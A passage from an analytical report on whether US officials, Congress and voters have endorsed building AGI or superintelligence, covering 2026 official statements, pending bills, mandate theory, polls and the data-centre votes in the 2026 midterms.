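Vance was more dismissive in September 2026. A former employee of an AI company had just warned that the technology had a greater than 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030, and the heads of several leading developers were asking for more government oversight. Vance told the New York Post on 14 September that he saw no evidence that AGI would destroy human life, according to Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (roughly, "Vance puts an end to the madness about 'AI that will destroy humanity'"). He suspected the companies of wanting rules that would shield them from antitrust law, and he was much more worried about the gradual loss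 of privacy than about killer robots.

Two weeks later, after the president's meeting with technology executives, Vance said of a robot takeover, "that's just not gonna happen". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he called hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far. He wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law before adding new regulation. An official who sees no great danger has less reason to stop anyone from building AGI, but that doesn't mean the official supports building it.

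Vance came closer to setting a limit on 1 December, when he told students at Samford University in Alabama that God gave dominion over the earth to man, not "a machine". The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* quotes him as predicting that superintelligence would be fine "so long as we remember that man must be in control of the robots".

Vance's remark is mild evidence that his support for AI is conditional. Taken literally, his condition would rule out any superintelligence that people could not control, and it would support the argument that American officials do not want to give up the power to govern. But Vance was using "superintelligence" as the White House does, and his subject was censorship. When he claimed that the administration had governed AI this way, his evidence was that there was less censorship on social media. Still, he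 could have complained about censorship without mentioning human control.

Clayton did not compare AI with human beings when describing the risk of not being first, so the remark belongs with the many endorsements of AI leadership.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave the speech that most resembles an endorsement of superintelligence. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He also called his country "the leader in frontier superintelligence" and saw no reason to pause further development, according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He said a good future would depend partly on "responsible companies that build it".

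Kratsios spoke the day after Trump introduced the new name, and he was evidently using "superintelligence" to mean AI. If he had meant what researchers mean by the word, he would have been claiming that the United States already had it. The official definition can't settle the matter, because Trump did not sign the order defining "Super Intelligence" until six days after Kratsios spoke, but a speech Kratsios gave to the same council in September 2025 nearly does. He said then that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI, and a year later he took the same position using "superintelligence" instead of "AI".

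In the speech, Kratsios also opposed pausing AI development and made no exception for systems that surpass people. According to MeriTalk, he described to the council a policy of "permissionless innovation", which usually means letting people build new things without first asking for approval. A company working on superintelligence could fairly cite this as permission, but not as a sign that the administration wants it to succeed.

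Kratsios also told the council that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf". By his account, Congress has a say in what Americans may build.

### Six texts in Congress

The texts below are about AGI, superintelligence or AI that builds its own successors. All except the China commission's recommendation came from members of Congress, and only one is law.

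| Text | Term or subject | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI roadmap, May 2024 | AGI, left for committees to define | Study | Advice to committees, not legislation |
| China commission's recommendation, November 2024 | AGI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task | Fund | Congress has not created the programme |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Artificial superintelligence that matches or exceeds people in most domains | Test advanced AI and plan for superintelligence | Not enacted |
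| Defence act for fiscal 2026, December 2025 | Technologies that could enable AGI | Study and prepare | Law, with a report due in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Recursive self-improvement, in a planned revision | Disclose and audit | Under revision by one of its two authors |
| Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Artificial superintelligence that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity | Ban | In committee in both chambers |

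In the Senate roadmap, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, urged Congress to work towards spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. They treated AGI separately, asking the relevant committees to define it with the help of experts, estimate its likelihood and dangers, and develop a policy on that basis. The senators were thus ready to fund progress in AI before they had a view on AGI, which makes it hard to argue that support for AI progress automatically includes support for AGI. They might have said, though, that the funding would bring AGI closer anyway.

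Six months later, the China commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI without calling for the study first. Congress later passed a much smaller measure that named AGI. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must forecast how AI might develop, including technologies that could lead to AGI, and examine what rivals are doing. It must also work out how the armed forces should adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist, and how to limit their risks.

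This is the nearest Congress has come to an official position on AGI. Legislators addressed the possibility of AGI in a statute and contemplated that the armed forces would use it, but they did not tell anyone to build it. Congress also didn't use the wording for an AGI goal that the commission had offered 13 months earlier.

The bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, goes further towards control. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could get around human control. Matching or exceeding people in most domains is close to what most people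 call AGI, so a system could meet the bill's definition of superintelligence well before it met the researchers' definition.

If superintelligence seemed likely, the bill would require officials to assess ways of preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". A nationalised developer could hardly claim to be pursuing its own goal with its own money. The bill could lead the government to stop superintelligence or to own it, so its sponsors can't be said to have endorsed either outcome.

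Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to prohibit superintelligence permanently. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gives their definition as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders asked, "Do we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control once it was smarter than people, and said he didn't think so. Both halves of the definition are hard to apply, at least in this summary. It is unclear whether a model that beats nearly everyone at mathematics but can't run an office exceeds human cognitive ability. A system no better than people overall could still be very good at designing viruses.

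The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. By most estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded that. The pause would therefore stop work on ordinary frontier models as well as on superintelligence, so a member of Congress could dislike superintelligence as much as Sanders does and still vote against the bill.

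In November, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI that vastly outperforms the best people. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress's top priority must be to pause advanced AI and ban artificial superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Most of the members who mention superintelligence in the researchers' sense thus want to prevent it, but colleagues who haven't spoken about it may not share that view.

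In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes provisions that include $100 million a year for a federal centre to evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, a requirement that large developers report serious safety incidents, and limits on state laws about frontier models. The article does not mention AGI. A co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said that the United States should "lead the world in artificial intelligence", so at least one member of Congress backed AI leadership while supporting a bill that apparently had no AGI goal.

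Trahan and Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act. By late November Trahan was reworking it, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. She wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. For people worried about superintelligence, these requirements may be more useful than a ban on it, because auditors can check how much of a company's research its models are doing, while there is no agreed way to tell when a system has surpassed every human. But requiring a company to disclose that it is automating its research would neither endorse nor forbid that research.

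Bills in the table that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will control both chambers by then, but with 56 Senate seats they will fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and they could not override a Trump veto without many Republicans. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has members from both parties who want to reduce AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. They evidently think a government can back leadership and still restrict what companies build.

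### What officials believe in private

Nobody with the power to commit the United States seems to have publicly made AGI or superintelligence, as researchers use the terms, a national goal. The president could do so by order, within the funding Congress provides, and Congress could do so by statute. Vance, Sacks and Kratsios could not have done so in an interview, although a clear statement from any of them would have been good evidence of what the president's policy meant.

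Officials' private beliefs may differ from their documents. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a podcast episode of March 2025, the journalist Ezra Klein reported that Ben Buchanan, the top adviser on AI in Biden's White House, thought AGI or something like it was "right on the horizon". Other former White House officials had been telling Klein that it would arrive during Trump's term. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 does not mention AGI. If Buchanan already held this view when the memorandum came out, the omission did not mean that everyone in the White House expected only modest systems. The same may be true of Trump's documents, as Ball's account of the Action Plan also suggests.

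Buchanan's forecast is strong evidence on the foreseeability test but weak evidence of approval. Officials who think AGI is a few years away cannot later claim to be surprised by it, and neither can Vance, since he has read "AI 2027".

On Dougherty's account, private beliefs also count for less because a company reading Order 14179 has no access to the conversations behind it. It can read Sacks's posts and Krishnan's interview, which both point away from AGI. A developer could fairly object that critics can't use these remarks to narrow the order while ignoring Buchanan's forecast or the applause at Stargate. None of these remarks should carry much weight against an order the president signed. But the developer still needs positive evidence that the order covers AGI, and an adviser's private expectation doesn't provide it.

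## What voters endorsed

Voters did not authorise a policy of AI dominance by electing Trump in November 2024. Candidates had told them very little about AI, and an election is a poor way to find out what voters think about any one policy. A developer might still cite the election as support for building AGI or superintelligence, since officials have not adopted either as a national goal. Trump said on election night that America had given him "an unprecedented and powerful mandate", and he made AI dominance national policy three days after taking office. Even if voters had authorised that policy, whether it includes AGI is in dispute, as earlier sections explain.

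### What the parties offered in 2024

Republican delegates adopted their platform on 15 July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* (2024). In its two sentences specifically about AI, quoted by Defense One (2024), the party promised to repeal President Biden's "dangerous" executive order and offered in its place "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Both sentences come under a general promise to lead the world in emerging industries, which also covers cryptocurrency and space.

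Nobody explained what "human flourishing" meant. Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) notes that Trump did not clarify the phrase in his acceptance speech at the party's convention. The article suggests the Vatican and the Chicago school of economics as possible sources, which shows how differently the phrase could be read. Six months after the convention, Trump made human flourishing one of the three purposes of Executive Order 14179.

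The promise to repeal Biden's order was specific. Trump had also made it at a rally in late 2023, and he kept it on his first day back in office. If voters gave him a mandate for anything in AI policy, it was for that repeal, and developers can't cite a comparable promise about AGI.

The Democratic platform had more than 41,000 words and the Republican platform about 5,000, according to Gradient Flow's *AI and Technology in the 2024 DNC Platform* (2024). But GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* counts only three mentions of AI in the Democratic platform, one of them in a list of industries in which the party wanted to create jobs. The party wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and that the government had to act fast to make sure it served the public interest (Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024)).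 The platform was also an uncertain guide to what the party's candidate would do. Axios' *Democrats unveil 2024 platform ahead of convention kickoff* (2024) reports that the platform committee wrote it before Biden left the race, and that it repeatedly mentions his goals for a second term.

Vice President Kamala Harris, who replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic nominee, was clearer about leadership than about any other AI issue. According to GZERO Media, she promised the Democratic convention that under her presidency America would lead the world in space and AI, and that America, not China, would win "the competition for the 21st century".

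Both major candidates wanted the United States to lead in AI, so voters could not support or oppose that goal by choosing between them. The election result therefore can't measure support for AI leadership. Nor can it measure support for building AGI or superintelligence, which neither platform adopted as a goal or proposed to prohibit.

Few people would have voted on the subject anyway. In September 2024, Gallup asked registered voters how important each of 22 issues was to their choice of president. The economy came first, with 52% calling it extremely important, and transgender rights came last. AI was not on the list, so its rank is unknown. It was also not among the five issues voters could choose from in the main exit poll in November, which were democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy. Some voters surely cared about AI, but pollsters tend to ask about the issues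 candidates are fighting over, and AI was not one of them.

### Can an election approve a policy?

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that presidents who claim mandates almost always claim too much. His article "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990) begins with the 1980 election, which Ronald Reagan won with slightly less than 51% of the vote. Reagan's running mate, George Bush, immediately called the result a mandate for peace, freedom and prosperity, among other things.

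Dahl accepted that winning an election gives a president the legal authority to govern, but he rejected the claim that it shows voters want the president's policies. A ballot records which candidate someone chose, but not why. People can vote for the same candidate for opposite reasons, or only because they dislike his opponent. The only way to learn their reasons is to ask a proper sample of them, and nobody did that before about 1940. Earlier presidents who claimed mandates, such as Andrew Jackson and Woodrow Wilson, therefore could not have known whether they were right. Researchers who examined surveys from 1980 found that many of Reagan's voters had mainly wanted to get rid of President Carter.

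Reagan at least campaigned hard on cutting taxes and spending more on defence, so most voters knew what he meant to do. The claim that voters authorised AGI in 2024 is much weaker, because Trump made no promise to build it. He also won 49.8% of the vote, a smaller share than Reagan won.

Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson answered this scepticism in their book *Mandate Politics* (2006). They focused on what happens when politicians believe voters have sent a message, more than on whether voters really sent one. Sometimes an election is so surprisingly one-sided that journalists and politicians agree on what voters were trying to say. Members of Congress who fear for their own seats then vote differently than usual. They identified three such elections in recent decades, in 1964, 1980 and 1994. The effect wears off within months, but laws passed in the meantime, such as those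 that created Medicare in 1965 and cut taxes under Reagan in 1981, can last much longer.

This account explains well why mandate claims matter in Washington and why politicians keep making them, but it doesn't show whether the claims are true. A bill can become law because legislators wrongly believe the public demanded it. Finding out whether voters approved of superintelligence therefore requires evidence about the voters themselves. Even by the book's looser standard, there was no mandate on AI in 2024, since the usual explanations of Trump's victory were inflation and immigration.

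A defender of the developers could appeal to the trustee view of representation, under which officials may act on their own judgement without a mandate from voters. But officials would still need to have made a judgement about AGI.

### How an unpopular position can win

Even if the parties had taken opposite sides on AI and everyone had known it, the winner's position might still have been the less popular one. In 1976, Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named this possibility Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian political scientist who wanted to replace permanent parties with temporary ones, each formed around a single issue.

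Two hypothetical parties, X and Y, disagree about prices, immigration and AI. Y wants the government to race to superintelligence and X does not. Every voter cares equally about the three issues and votes for the party she agrees with on most of them. The table shows which party each group of voters agrees with on each issue.

| Group | Prices | Immigration | AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
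| First 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Second 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| Third 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Remaining 40% | X | X | X | X |
| Total for X | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Y wins the election by 60% to 40%. But on AI, the third group agrees with X, as do the 40% who agree with X about everything, so 60% of voters oppose the race to superintelligence. Voters split the same way on prices and immigration. Y's leader could claim a mandate for all three policies, even though 60% of voters oppose each one.

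Y's positions average 40% support here, and the figure could be lower with more issues. To win, a party needs the votes of slightly more than half the electorate, and each of those voters has to agree with it on slightly more than half the issues. If everyone else disagrees with it on everything, its positions average only a little over 25% support.

The table unrealistically assumes that voters weigh all issues equally. Dropping that assumption further weakens any claim to a mandate. If every voter cared only about prices, a party with a popular policy on prices could win every vote even with an AI policy that nobody liked. The 2024 election was closer to this case than to the one in the table, because AI was barely an issue.

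However, the paradox only shows what is possible. Y could also win with 60% support for its AI policy, so we can't infer voters' views on that policy from the election result. To find out what people think about AI, pollsters have to ask them about it directly, with separate questions on leading in AI and building superintelligence to see whether they distinguish the two.

### Two questions for the same public

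In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. Gallup ran the survey with SCSP, the group that wanted AGI to be the ultimate purpose of the Action Plan. The question is about how advanced the technology is, not how widely people use it, so it suits the inclusion argument better than a question about market share would have. But it only compares the United States with other countries and doesn't measure AI against human ability.

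The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about expert-level and superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute published the results in the same month as its statement calling for a prohibition, so it had an obvious interest in the answer. SCSP had a similar interest in the lead being seen as important.

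Together the two results give a lower limit on how many people want the lead and oppose superintelligence. If 79% of people hold the first view, then 21% don't. Even if all of that 21% were among the 64% who oppose superintelligence, another 43% of the public would have to hold both views. The general formula is a + b − 100%, where a is the share who back the lead and b is the share who oppose superintelligence:

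79% + 64% − 100% = 43%

At least 43% of voters both supported American leadership in AI and opposed superintelligence. The share could be as high as 64%, if everyone who opposed superintelligence also supported American leadership. Even the minimum is a little over half of the 79% who supported American leadership, so a developer who counts all of them as supporters of superintelligence would be wrong about most of them.

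The calculation strictly requires the same people to have answered both questions, but the answers came from two different samples, about five months apart. Each result could also be off by a few points. Subtracting three points from each lowers the minimum to 37%, which is still a large group but slightly less than half of those who support the lead. A bigger problem is that the 64% includes people who oppose building superhuman AI now but would accept it once somebody had proved it safe.

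An older poll avoids this last difficulty. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,118 Americans with the polling firm YouGov in September 2023. Of those surveyed, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, and 16% disagreed. Using this figure gives a minimum of 42%, although the two polls were taken more than a year and a half apart.

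Someone can, without contradiction, want the United States to have the best AI in the world and want nobody to build superintelligence. The two wishes would conflict only if a rival seemed about to build it. Aschenbrenner would say that this is the situation that matters, and he would have a point, because we can't tell from the two percentages what that person would want then.

A few pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and caution. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME,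 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the question said this approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign enemies, which made it hard to reject. A fairer question would also have mentioned what might happen if China built such AI first.

These numbers should be read with some caution, because people sometimes give opinions on things they know nothing about. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Many people who answer questions about superintelligence have probably never thought about it, and they may be reacting mainly to the word "superhuman". Answers to the question about the lead have the same weakness, so if shallow opinions don't count, neither the developers' 79% nor their critics'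 64% can be used as evidence.

### Newer polls about speed and safety

Polls from autumn 2026 show public unease about AI, but they mostly measure opinions about its pace. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The figure matches the one for superhuman AI a year earlier, but the questions are different. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because her job is changing every few months, without objecting to where it ends up in 2060.

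A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances. The poll suggests that the public does not want AI research to end, but it is little evidence of support for building superintelligence, since people can want today's AI to keep improving up to some limit without backing everything that progress might lead to.

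*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, is more useful on the president's own policy because it covered that policy directly. Of those surveyed, 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Among Republicans, 40% approved and slightly more were unsure. Asked for their own priority in AI, 76% of respondents chose safety and 12% chose innovation, while 55% said Trump put innovation first.

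The choice between safety and innovation is rather loaded, since few people like to oppose safety and most would presumably want some of each. The approval figures don't have this problem. By then Trump had spent 20 months pursuing AI dominance, and fewer than one in five likely voters said he was handling AI well. They may have disapproved for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, including a general dislike of Trump, whose overall approval in the same survey was 37%. But his approval on AI was 18 points lower. It's hard to conclude from these numbers that voters had come to endorse his AI policy after the election, whatever they thought before it.

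### Data centres and the November 2026 midterms

Candidates barely discussed AI in the 2024 election, but voters talked a great deal about data centres in the 2026 midterms. Candidates spent up to $40 million on advertisements about data centres, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many of them (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). The day after the vote, the magazine Reason ran the headline *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

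Nine days later, Newsweek ran almost the opposite headline, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The article quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked what had driven people's vote. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%), according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin).

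Both results can be right because they measure different things. Buchanan's 1% shows that few people voted mainly because of AI. NBC's 56% shows that many had data centres in mind, but the question let voters rate data centres highly without ranking them against prices or other issues. On either measure, voters had bigger worries. CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit poll that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and that the cost of living was crucial for many groups that moved towards the Democrats. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, similarly describes a coalition united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most. This is close to Dahl's view of the 1980 election.

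Another weakness of the NBC figure as evidence about AI is that accounts of the question differ. Lau and colleagues, who see a mandate in the figure, say the question was about AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres alone. If Nazzaro and Frazin are right, the best-known evidence of a mandate on AI policy comes from a question about data centres.

In some places voters could decide directly. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, with voters favouring limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to review certain developments, including data centres. Of the 40, voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them, so some commentators' claim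 that voters approved 40 restrictions is inaccurate. The 27 included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Nine of the 40 were not binding.

Ballot measures avoid most of the problems with reading an election, including Ostrogorski's paradox, because voters answer one question at a time. The results are therefore much better evidence of what people wanted than the race for Congress, at least in the places that voted, which were mostly small and chose to hold a vote. But voters were deciding whether to have data centres. Many of the measures applied only to large projects, and the most common threshold in the Midwest was 25 megawatts of electricity, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A limit like that applies whether a data centre is used to train a superintelligence or to stream films.

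Someone in Ohio who voted to ban data centres might be happy for OpenAI to build superintelligence in Arizona, just as most people who fly would still vote against a new airport next to their house. Others may have used the only vote they were offered to express their view of AI as a whole. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI" as well as higher energy prices.

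There is some evidence for his view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while people who thought AI would help society were more open to one. So opinions about data centres and AI are related. But Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their community, and more people gave the environment as a reason than AI. Asked to explain their view in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility bills. The one distrustful respondent the researchers quote wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale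 deployment.

The Future of Life Institute had asked people about a similar view a year earlier, but this respondent was talking about deploying AI, not building superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that the voters he had heard from in Texas and Michigan weren't angry about any particular thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. He also doubted that opposition to data centres in some areas amounted to a national mandate, because other parts of the country want the investment.

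The reported exit polls and the local measures didn't cover whether the United States should stay ahead in AI or whether anyone should build machines that surpass people. The midterms therefore don't show that voters had turned against AI leadership, and the data-centre votes don't show support for the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence.

Politicians may still act as if voters had given a verdict on AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he promised to stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost, to a Democrat who said Abbott had stopped them in name only. If Grossback, Peterson and Stimson are right, a defeat of this size could make Republicans in Congress unusually willing to vote for limits on AI in the first months of 2027, provided they come to believe AI was part of the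 reason for it.

Lau and colleagues report that, as of December, Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he wanted one.
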